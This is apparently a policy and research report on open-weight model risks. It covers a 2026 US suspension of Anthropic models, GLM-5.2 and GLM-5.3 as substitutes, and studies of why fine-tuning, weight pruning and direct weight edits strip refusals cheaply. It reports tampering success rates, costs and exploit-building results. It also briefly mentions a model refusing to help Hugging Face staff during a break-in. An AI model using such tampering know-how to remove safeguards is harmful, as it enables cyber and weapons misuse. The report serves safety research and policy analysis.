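A government can restrict a closed model within hours, but it has no comparable way to withdraw an open-weight one. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an order that led it to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the Commerce Department now required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model, even inside the United States.

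Anthropic complied but objected. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it argued that recalling every model with a bypass this narrow would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in saying so. But its main factual point was that other public models could find the same flaws. This is the weakest-link argument applied to regulation, because removing one model does little while equivalent ones remain available.

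Accounts differ on how soon after the US restrictions Z.ai released GLM-5.2, because it released the model in two steps. According to Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, subscribers got access on June 13 and Z.ai published the weights on June 16. CAISI gives the same date for the weights. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* puts the release one day after the restrictions, which is correct for subscriber access, but the weights came out four days after them.

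The order probably did not cause the release. *Fable 5突遭下架，GLM-5.2全量开放* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, presented GLM-5.2 as China's answer to the shutdown but also mentioned that some subscribers had begun testing it about two days earlier. Z.ai had evidently finished the model before it could have known about the order, though it may have moved up the announcement to take advantage of the news.

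Reports also disagree about how long the shutdown lasted. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, says two weeks, and Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, says about three. The department lifted the controls on June 30 and Fable 5 returned the next day, so the public had no access to it for a little under 19 days, while GLM-5.2 remained available throughout.

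### Did GLM-5.2 replace the restricted models?

GLM-5.2 was a good substitute on some work but a poor one on the hardest tasks. CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. CAISI also tested Mythos Preview and two other closed models, with their system-level safeguards switched off. It did not test the later Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The scores are percentages.

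| Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Fixing reported software bugs | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| High-school competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

All four models scored close to the maximum in mathematics, so that test can't show which is better. GLM-5.2 was much further behind in hacking and in rewriting whole programs. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote.

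Direct comparisons with Fable 5 are rarer. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports a test of business documents such as spreadsheets and memos, in which Fable 5 had an Elo rating of 1,587, Opus 4.8 had 1,356 and GLM-5.2 had 1,266. On the usual Elo scale, the 321-point gap between Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 means GLM-5.2 should win about 14% of comparisons. However, *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 overtook Fable 5 on a web design leaderboard.

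GLM-5.2 looked closer to the leading models in some security tests. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that the security firm Semgrep tested how well models find a common flaw that lets one user open another user's data. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, against 37% and 28% for two versions of Anthropic's coding tool. But Semgrep's purpose-built system scored between 53% and 61%, so the software around a model can matter more than the choice of model. Finding one type of flaw is also easier than building the browser exploits in CAISI's tests.

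GLM-5.2 was often not the closest substitute for legitimate customers, because Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 remained available throughout. Misusers lost little in the shutdown, because Mythos 5 had only ever been open to approved organisations and Fable 5 diverted cyber requests to a weaker model. They also gained a more compliant model in GLM-5.2. The US order therefore harmed defenders and ordinary users far more than it harmed attackers.

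### What caution still achieves

Careful developers' safeguards still help. In the formula above, a weakly protected model lowers the barrier only for tasks it is able to do. For harder tasks, attackers must get past the closed models' safeguards or wait for an open-weight model to catch up. AISI estimates that wait at several months for cyber skills and describes it as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act first.

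The delay is valuable only if defenders can use it. During the first two weeks of the June shutdown, approved security teams lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else. The delay may also vary. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Uren argues that the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors is unwinnable and that governments should focus on better security. This is a good argument for hardening networks, but a few months' delay makes that work easier too.

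The strongest open-weight models are also too large for some people to run. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights and takes up 1.51 terabytes, as Willison notes, far more than a home computer can handle. Even the compressed version that CAISI tested would fill about two thirds of the memory in a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. But a misuser can rent such a server or pay for access to somebody else's copy, and AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack with GLM-5.2 cost about $46. Hosting companies can see who their customers are, so the hardware requirements may lead some misusers to use services that could notice them.

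But that barrier is falling. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai's August model has 320 billion weights, less than half as many as GLM-5.2, yet is better at hacking. Hackers also need less skill than before. OALABS found that the hacker with 14 victims often typed only vague instructions and left the AI to find weaknesses and write the attack code.

Differences between developers also have some benefits. When developers use different tests and release policies, outsiders can compare the results and find where one company's safeguards miss a danger or block harmless work. Hugging Face's staff could turn to GLM-5.2 during a break-in only because Z.ai had made different choices from the company whose model refused to help them. A single standard would remove some of these alternatives, and a mistake in it would affect every developer at once. For example, if Anthropic was right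 that the bypass was trivial, applying the June order's rule to all companies would have taken every leading closed model offline and left the open-weight ones running.

This objection is stronger against uniform rules than against a minimum standard, which would raise the lowest barrier while leaving developers free to add other protections and try different methods. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties judge each developer's argument for safety and that countries harmonise the evidence they require. It also acknowledges that developers can have very different ideas of good risk assessment, so any shared minimum would need an outside body to decide whether each developer had met it.

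## Why does fine-tuning remove refusals so easily?

Fine-tuning removes refusals easily because refusal training mostly changes how a model responds to harmful requests and leaves the knowledge needed to answer them in place. Someone fine-tuning the model only has to change its responses, not teach it chemistry or hacking. Researchers broadly agree on this, but they disagree about what refusal training changes inside a model and why fine-tuning undoes it so quickly.

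### A small change to a large model

Pretraining uses vastly more text than refusal training. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) took models pretrained on two to three trillion word fragments and trained them to answer safely with 1,000 to 10,000 examples. At a few hundred fragments each, 10,000 examples come to about a millionth of the pretraining text. Large developers probably use far more safety examples, but these are still a tiny fraction of the pretraining text.

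A toy calculation shows how a small change can have a large effect. Suppose a model can respond to a harmful request in only two ways, by refusing or by complying. It computes a score for each, and $d$ is the refusal score minus the compliance score. The probability that it refuses is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

A model that refuses 98% of the time has log-odds of refusal $d = 3.9$. If fine-tuning lowers $d$ by 5, to $-1.1$, the model refuses only about 25% of the time, even though its knowledge is unchanged.

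Real models score many thousands of possible next words, but researchers can measure something close to $d$. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took the highest score of any refusal word at the start of an answer and subtracted the highest score of any compliance word. In a model with refusal training, this margin became positive in the last layers, the final stages of the computation. After they fine-tuned the model on 100 harmless examples, the refusal score still rose from layer to layer, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher, so the margin stayed negative.

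Fine-tuning has this effect because of what it optimises. For a request $x$ and an example answer made up of the words $y_1, y_2, \dots$, it adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

Here $D$ is the set of examples and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to the next word, given the request and the answer so far. The loss is large wherever the model gives the example's next word a low probability. It has no separate term for safety, so if the examples contain no refusals, nothing in the training preserves the model's tendency to refuse.

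In the toy model, the loss on an example of compliance is $-\log(1-p)$, and its slope with respect to $d$ is $p$. The loss on an example of refusal is $-\log p$, with slope $-(1-p)$. So when the model refuses 98% of the time, the slope is 0.98 for an example of compliance, which pushes $d$ down, and -0.02 for an example of refusal, which pushes it up. Once the model nearly always refuses, more refusal training has almost no effect, while a few examples of compliance have their largest effect.

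The same arithmetic makes refusals easy to restore. When a model refuses 25% of the time, an example of refusal pushes it toward refusing with a force of 0.75. Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, 10 safety examples were enough to bring harmful answers back to zero. Ten examples could hardly have retaught the model what counts as harmful, so it had presumably kept most of that knowledge.

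### The first few words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that refusal training works mainly on the first few words of an answer. In their tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, began 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Even a model without refusal training tends to continue safely after such an opening, because ordinary text usually does. The purely pretrained version gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests, but to only 2% when the researchers began its answer with an apology and a refusal. Refusal training can therefore get most of its effect by making a few openings more likely.

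Qi and colleagues compared how the pretrained and refusal-trained versions of a model predicted each word in a set of harmful answers. Their predictions differed a lot over the first few words and much less after that. When the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the refusal-trained model's rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to more than 50%.

The probability that a model gives a harmful answer is roughly the chance that it starts one multiplied by the chance that it then continues. If refusal training cuts the chance of starting from 75% to 2% but leaves the chance of continuing at 90%, harmful answers fall from 68% to 1.8%. Fine-tuning then only has to restore the chance of starting to bring nearly all of them back. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on harmful examples, the loss and the resulting updates were largest for the opening words, as this hypothetical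 example would suggest, and the model's predictions changed most there.

Later theory supports this account. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that common forms of refusal training mostly change how the model predicts the early words of a response and leave its predictions of later words close to the pretrained model's. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that any method of training a model word by word will tend to have this effect, because early words influence every later prediction and so receive more of the training signal.

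But developers may be able to avoid it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that changing the order of the training examples suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard training, measured over the whole answer. Between the 20th and 100th word fragments, the suppression was still 2.7 times as strong.

Deeper refusals may not survive deliberate tampering. Qi and colleagues trained a model to return to refusing even after its answer had begun harmfully. Fine-tuning on harmless data then removed fewer of its refusals, but fine-tuning on harmful examples could still remove them. Shallow training therefore explains part of the fragility, and perhaps most of the accidental loss of refusals, but further training can still change refusals that extend deeper into the answer.

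A model also seems to go on recognising harm after it has started to comply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that internal signs of this recognition grew stronger further into a harmful answer, and were clearest when the researchers inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn.

### A small share of the weights

Refusals may also be fragile because they depend on few of a model's weights. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched two Llama-2 chat models for weights that mattered for refusing but not for general ability. These made up about 3% of the total. Removing them stopped the smaller model from refusing almost entirely, but its average accuracy on six standard tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before.

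Protecting these weights during fine-tuning does little to preserve refusals, which suggests that refusals don't depend on them alone. Wei and colleagues froze the most safety-relevant weights and fine-tuned the rest on 100 harmless examples. The model failed to refuse 94% of harmful requests whether they froze none of the weights or nearly half, and 89% when they froze two thirds. The test counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a failure, so it probably overstates how many answers would have been useful to a criminal. The comparison between frozen and unfrozen models still holds, and the researchers suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safeguard.

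Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, dispute the idea that safety occupies a separate part of the model. They studied directions, meaning patterns of change across many weights, in five Llama and Qwen models with up to seven billion weights. The directions that changed most during safety training amplified the effects of both useful and harmful fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned models on a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples and then removed these directions from the resulting weight changes, the models became less harmful but also worse at mathematics.

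These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Wei and colleagues also found a lot of overlap. When they removed the weights that scored highest for safety without sparing those needed for general ability, accuracy dropped to about 35%. Refusals in the Llama-2 models did rely on a small set of weights, but other training may still affect those weights. The overlap that Ponkshe and colleagues describe is arguably the bigger problem for a developer, because it means there is no separate part of the model to lock.

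Newer measurements also suggest that refusal behavior is concentrated within a model, but they don't prove that it is separate from the model's other behavior. Guo and colleagues estimated how sensitive a model's answers were to small changes in its weights. The most sensitive direction of change accounted for 49% of the sensitivity they measured for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. They also cite work that links refusal to a simple feature of a model's internal activity.

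### A pull back towards earlier behaviour

Ji and colleagues explain the fragility by the amount of data behind each behaviour. They treat a language model as a way of compressing its training text. A model has limited capacity, so it does best overall by fitting the largest bodies of text most closely. If further training disturbs it, their theory predicts that

$$|D_i| \times \Delta_i \approx \text{constant},$$

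where $|D_i|$ is the size of dataset $i$ and $\Delta_i$ is how much the model's fit to that dataset worsens. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. If the pretraining data is a million times larger than the safety data, the fit to the safety data should worsen a million times as much.

That figure shouldn't be taken literally. The theory depends on an assumption about how often different texts occur, which Ji and colleagues acknowledge is its main limitation. It also treats all the data as one collection, but developers train models in stages, and the latest stage can influence a model more than its size suggests.

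The experiments are more persuasive. Ji and colleagues trained models on different amounts of safe data and then on smaller amounts of unsafe data. Models with more safety training started out safer but lost that safety faster, and the decline levelled off as they approached their pretrained behaviour. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. If this pattern holds in larger models, refusals could become easier to remove as models improve, but the largest model in the size comparison had only seven billion weights.

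In a separate test, they compared how hard it was to train a model towards a later stage of fine-tuning (forwards) and towards an earlier one (backwards). Training backwards produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that the examples that most strongly contradict a refusal-trained model's predictions do the most to trigger this reversion.

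Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, confirm the pull but find that it works in both directions. Models they had trained to misbehave returned to normal after a little training on ordinary answers. The pull is therefore towards the model's earlier state, whether that was better or worse.

They also explain why some refusals are easier to lose than others. In the simplest version of their theory, the pull on a model's behaviour is

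$$F = -S\sum_i q_i^2 + (1-S)\sum_j r_j^2,$$

where $S$ is the probability of a safe answer, $q_i$ is the share of safe answers that use word $i$ at a given point, and $r_j$ is the same for unsafe answers. If every refusal starts with the same word, the first sum is 1. If ten openings are equally common, it is 0.1. A model that answers safely 98% of the time would therefore feel roughly ten times as much pull away from safety in the first case. The stock apologies that Qi and colleagues observed are close to the bad end of this scale.

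Huang and colleagues tested the prediction with four sets of safety examples, ranging from answers that followed a fixed template to answers in many styles. Models trained on the more uniform answers lost their safety faster, even when the later training had nothing to do with safety. The researchers did not measure the forces and describe the results as consistent with the theory.

The researchers also found that models with more safety training in their past relearned safe behaviour faster after losing it, even when compared with models that currently looked equally unsafe. Some trace of the earlier training had survived, which does not fit a simple return to pretraining. Models also relearned bad behaviour faster if they had more training in it before, so a repaired model may look safe and still relapse quickly.

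How a developer trained its model probably matters too. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found at least one effective form of tampering for each of the 21 models tested. But training after pretraining had opposite effects on tamper resistance in the Llama-3 and Qwen3 families. A theory based only on the amount of data would not predict this difference.

### Why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals too

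Someone who fine-tunes a model for ordinary work usually trains it on harmless requests paired with helpful answers. These examples don't directly teach the model to answer harmful requests. But training on them makes helpful openings more likely by adjusting weights that also affect how the model responds to harmful requests. Because the examples include no refusals, nothing in the training counteracts this effect.

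How much fine-tuning weakens refusals depends heavily on the training data. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data to make 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. In the main experiment, which used low-rank fine-tuning on seven of the models, compliance rose by at least that much in 54 of the 63 versions trained on varied instructions. Training on mathematics problems or medical exam questions usually changed compliance by only a few points, although mathematics raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model.

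A likely reason is that varied instructions teach a model to answer whatever it is asked, while exam questions teach a narrower habit. Even the same data can have different effects. Repeating the training with another random seed changed compliance by up to 26 points. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, learning to summarise conversations raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%, while a model from Google's Gemma family barely changed. A clinic therefore can't assume its own fine-tuned model is safe just because somebody else's version passed a test.

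How easily fine-tuning removes refusals also depends on the method. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a Llama model on 100 harmless examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 6% to 75%. Low-rank fine-tuning on the same number of examples did not raise the rate, but with 5,000 examples the rate reached 45%. Full fine-tuning also substantially reduced the model's score on a general-knowledge test, from 69% to 55%, though it affected refusals far more.

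### Recognising harm without refusing

A model might stop refusing because it no longer recognises harmful requests, or because it recognises them and answers anyway. Cao and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained each probe to separate harmful from harmless requests in the original model, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Using the activity at the end of each request, the probes still classified at least 97.7% of requests correctly in every version, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests.

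The change appeared slightly later, just before the answer began. At that point, harmful requests looked more like harmless ones in the versions with weakened refusals, and the probe typically missed 39% of the harmful ones. The more the separation between the two kinds of request shrank, the more often the model complied. This alone doesn't prove that the shift caused the compliance, because a probe shows what information a model contains but not whether the model uses it.

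Guo and colleagues have more direct evidence of a cause. They copied the final layer's activity from a refusing model into its fine-tuned version, which restored 97% of the margin between refusal and compliance. Copying the fine-tuned version's activity into the refusing model made that model favour compliance. Making the fine-tuned model start its answers with an apology also cut the share of harmful answers, from 60% to 2% in one version and from 86% to 35% in another. They conclude that fine-tuning breaks the connection between recognising harm and refusing, although they tested only two model families, with models of seven and eight billion weights.

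This makes it less likely that a few badly chosen examples cause the damage. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* reviews explanations based on the data, such as its similarity to the original safety examples. Guo and colleagues tested the related idea that the damage comes from examples whose updates conflict with safety. One method of choosing the least conflicting examples cut harmful answers to 53%, from 76% with a random selection. The choice of examples therefore affects how much damage occurs, but avoiding the worst ones does not prevent it.

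Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a mathematical reason why harmless training might do damage even if it starts out unrelated to safety. A model has billions of weights, and if refusals are sensitive to only a few directions of change, an unrelated update should almost always miss them. But the best direction for the new task shifts as training proceeds. Under their assumptions, this bends the path towards the sensitive directions by an amount proportional to $\gamma t^2$, where $t$ is training time and $\gamma$ is the strength of the bending. The damage grows with the square of that movement, so it is proportional to

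$$\lambda\gamma^2t^4,$$

where $\lambda$ is how sharply safety depends on those directions. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16.

The result applies only early in training. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, typical compliance rose 22 points in total, 9 of them in the first eighth of training, so any slow start was brief. If safety and ordinary learning overlap as much as Ponkshe and colleagues found, harmless training could damage refusals from the first update, without any bending.

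### Why removing refusals in one area affects others

Refusals in different areas seem to rely partly on the same mechanisms. In the toy model, suppose $d$ for each area is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to that area, and equals 3.9 for both hacking and biased content. Fine-tuning on hacking requests lowers the shared part by 3 and the hacking part by 2. The model now refuses 25% of hacking requests, as in the earlier example, but its refusals of biased content also drop from 98% to 71%, even though its fine-tuning included no such requests.

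Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*. They removed refusals in one area at a time from a Mistral model and a Qwen model, each with seven billion weights, and measured the effect on refusals in other areas. The figures are refusal scores out of 100, and "Safety" here is one of the paper's seven categories.

| Model and area tested | Original | After removing cybersecurity refusals | After removing "safety" refusals |
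|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral: cybersecurity | 67 | 6 | 10 |
| Mistral: "safety" | 94 | 64 | 37 |
| Mistral: bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 |
| Qwen: cybersecurity | 93 | 10 | 13 |
| Qwen: "safety" | 98 | 91 | 18 |
| Qwen: bias | 100 | 94.5 | 62 |

Removing the "safety" refusals weakened refusals in other areas more than removing the cybersecurity ones did. In the Mistral model, it lowered cybersecurity refusals almost as much as targeting them directly. Before changing the model, Mushtaq and colleagues found a matching pattern in its internal activity. Its representation of "safety" overlapped with those of all the other areas, while its representation of cybersecurity overlapped mainly with that of "safety". This is a correlation in one small model, but it fits the idea that refusals spread or disappear together across subjects with overlapping representations.

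Fine-tuning can partly separate refusals in one area from refusals in others. When Mushtaq and colleagues included examples of refusals from the other areas in the training, the models recovered many of their refusals in those areas and still complied much more often in the targeted one. A company that needs a model to discuss hacking can therefore limit the loss of refusals in other areas, but only if it thinks to include such examples.

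## How little does it take, and does the model stay capable?

A few dozen harmful examples can remove most of a model's refusals, and the altered model usually keeps most of its general ability. The most thorough evidence comes from models with up to eight billion weights, far smaller than the models that cause the most concern. But in 2026 Anthropic removed nearly all the refusals from GLM-5.3, one of the most capable open-weight models, for about $4,400.

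### Ten examples in 2023

In October 2023, Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples could override many of the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service and paid about $0.20.

The price was low because the service charged by the amount of text and OpenAI supplied the computers, whereas someone who tampers with an open-weight model has to find the hardware. The experiment also left open whether the model's answers were still good, which matters because a model that answers every request is dangerous only if they are.

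### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tried to measure both things at once. They work at FAR.AI and studied Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with between 0.5 and 405 billion weights. To strip the Llama models, they fine-tuned them on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They then estimated each model's "effective dangerous capability" as

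$$E = a \times c,$$

where $a$ is its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and $c$ is the share of openly dangerous biology requests that it complies with. The safety gap is $E$ after tampering minus $E$ before.

The gap grew with model size in both families, perhaps because larger models know more of the answers. If tampering raises compliance from $c_0$ to $c_1$ and leaves accuracy $a$ unchanged, the gap is $a(c_1 - c_0)$. Suppose a small model answers 35% of the questions correctly, a large one answers 75%, and tampering raises the compliance of both from 5% to 90%. The gap is then 0.30 for the small model and 0.64 for the large one, even though the large model's refusals were no easier to remove.

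The absolute values mean less than the trend. With four options per question, a model that knows nothing gets about 25% right, so it would have a gap of 0.21 in this example. Subtracting the effect of guessing would make the increase with size steeper. Multiplying the two rates also assumes that a model is as accurate on the requests it accepts as on the test, which uses different questions.

Dombrowski and colleagues describe their measure as a proxy. A direct test would compare the model's answers to realistic dangerous requests with experts' answers. They knew of no such test, and publishing one could be a security risk. Instead, they used one language model to write requests and another to discard those it classified as safe. The resulting requests are uneven, and one published example is a question about an antidote to strychnine.

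In one study, researchers edited the weights directly, without any training, to suppress the internal signal that leads to a refusal. This needed less computing power than fine-tuning and did less harm to the quality of the models' answers to ordinary questions. Fine-tuning experiments may therefore overstate how much of a model's ability an attacker has to give up to remove its safeguards.

### TamperBench

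An experiment can make a model seem harder to tamper with than it is if the researchers choose poor training settings. Hossain and colleagues designed TamperBench to reduce this problem by searching for the worst result. They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with between 0.6 and eight billion weights, against nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, six fine-tune it on harmful data, and one disturbs its internal activity as it runs. They ran 40 trials with different settings for each pairing of model and method, or about 7,500 in total.

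A language model graded each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the answer complied and how specific and convincing it was. For each pairing, Hossain and colleagues kept the trial with the highest average grade, provided the model had lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A model that started at 45% therefore had to score at least 40.5%.

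Without that limit, tampering can produce a model that complies with any request but is too incapable to be useful. The version of Qwen3-8B that looked most harmful scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59% before tampering.

Even with the limit, every one of the 21 models scored above 0.74 in its worst case. Undefended models with seven or eight billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. The most effective method, which averaged 0.84, combined fine-tuning with a jailbreak by training the model to comply with a particular kind of prompt. Plain fine-tuning on harmful data was almost as effective, averaging 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 with the low-rank method.

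Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores, but much less. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 across the two harmless methods. That figure also comes from the most damaging of 40 trials. A company customising a model for ordinary work has no reason to look for the most damaging settings, so its own results would usually be better.

The 10% limit is a rougher check on ability than it sounds. Hossain and colleagues used 560 questions, so a model's score can move by about two points by chance, and a model that starts at 45% can lose only 4.5 points before it reaches the limit. They chose MMLU-Pro partly because, when scores on it fell by at least 10%, scores on tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions did too in 79% to 89% of cases. But the limit depends on other abilities holding up when the MMLU-Pro score does, and those figures don't establish that.

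### Why Llama and Qwen differed

Hossain and colleagues compared pretrained models with the finished versions that developers release. After harmful tampering, the finished Qwen3 models were usually less harmful than the pretrained ones. At four billion weights, the finished model's average harmfulness score was 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the pretrained model. In the Llama-3 family, the finished models scored higher than the pretrained ones, clearly at one billion weights but only slightly at three and eight billion.

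Part of the difference comes from how well the models answer rather than how often they refuse. The finished and pretrained Llama models refused about equally often after tampering, but the finished ones wrote better answers, which raised their scores. The finished Qwen models refused more often than the pretrained ones and also gave worse answers to harmful requests. A lower score therefore doesn't prove that a model's refusals survived, since tampering may just have made its answers worse.

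The finished and pretrained versions of the Qwen3 model with four billion weights were also much closer in their worst cases, at 0.85 and 0.89 respectively, than in their averages. Anyone who tried several methods would probably not notice the advantage.

### Models with added defences

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to be more robust. The ordinary version scored 0.88 in its worst case. A defence called CRL reduced this only to 0.87, but it lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26.

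Another defence, TAR, lowered the worst case by 0.12 but made the model much less capable. Before any tampering, the TAR model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, against about 45% for the ordinary version. It often ignored the instruction to answer with a letter, but even a grader that allowed for this gave it only 24%, so few people would choose it for legitimate work.

In a separate experiment, Hossain and colleagues applied each of seven published defences to three models. Four of the defences changed the average score under harmful tampering by no more than 0.04 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR reduced the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Llama model but had no effect on the other two models.

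The remaining two defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 10%, and tampering still produced average harmfulness of at least 0.70. When Hossain and colleagues trained a model on the same data without CTRL's selection of examples, its score also collapsed, so the data or the training settings probably caused the drop seen with CTRL.

Some of these defences were built for weaker attacks, so Hossain and colleagues tuned two of them against a milder attack that used less training and only a small share of harmful data. One of the two, Booster, cut the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the pretrained Llama-3-8B. Such a defence could help a company whose training data accidentally contains a few harmful examples. Against the full-strength attack, every model still reached at least 0.82 with the tuned defences.

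### From eight billion weights to seventy

Hossain and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on larger models, with 30 trials for each and only one or two kinds of tampering. Low-rank fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples gave Qwen3-32B a score of 0.86, against 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, against 0.83 for the smaller version. The jailbreak-based method produced almost the same score on the two Qwen models, 0.88 and 0.89.

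These tests give no sign that larger models are harder to tamper with. They are weaker evidence that larger models are easier to tamper with, because the grader rewards specific and convincing answers, and larger models tend to write better ones.

### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

Few of these models could do much damage even if they complied with every request, but GLM-5.3 could. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) describes the results that Fasano and colleagues published in September. In 410 attempts to exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit 50 times and Claude Mythos Preview 56 times. On 100 tasks that involved taking control of other open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed at all of them. The gaps between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough to be due to chance.

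Anthropic's researchers also tried working with GLM-5.3. One of them had it examine a private copy of a popular browser for a day, while giving the model less than an hour of attention. It found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned a known Chrome bug into a working chain of exploits in eight hours, a run that would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

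CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3, published 12 days earlier, sounds less alarming. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on the Chrome tasks and the best US model scored 100%. CAISI counted the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits in single attempts. A model with a 12% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in three attempts about 32% of the time, even without partial credit.

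The two assessments agree more closely than these scores suggest. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best US models on cyber tasks. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, so if GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview, it would also be about four months behind.

The original GLM-5.3 refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests. After Anthropic edited its weights directly, without fine-tuning, it refused between 2% and 12% and did no worse on science questions. The edited model also went along with a simulated attack in all 50 runs. This is the top of Anthropic's range of 64% to 100%, and the lower figures are for prompts alone. Fifty runs are too few to show that the model would never refuse, since a true refusal rate of up to about 6% could give the same result.

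Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the weights are public, so other researchers can repeat the edit. According to Vonk, other people put modified versions online within days of the release.

### Compliance and useful help

Most of these scores measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, which is easier to test than whether its answers would work. TamperBench's grader gives higher scores to specific, convincing answers, but made-up answers can also be specific and convincing. Qwen3-0.6B was among the models that scored above 0.74, but it has about a thousandth as many weights as the largest open-weight models, and nobody would expect it to guide someone through making a weapon.

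Scores on MMLU-Pro and science questions are some evidence that a model is still capable after tampering, but they don't test the dangerous task. The exploit tests are more direct, because an exploit either works or fails. But they cover only hacking, and researchers can't check instructions for a biological weapon the same way.

Automated graders also disagree with one another. Hossain and colleagues rescored the same answers with a second grader, a small model trained to imitate the first kind of scoring. The figures are averages under harmful tampering.

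| Model | Main grader | Second grader |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with CRL | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-4B, finished | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B, pretrained only | 0.84 | 0.75 |

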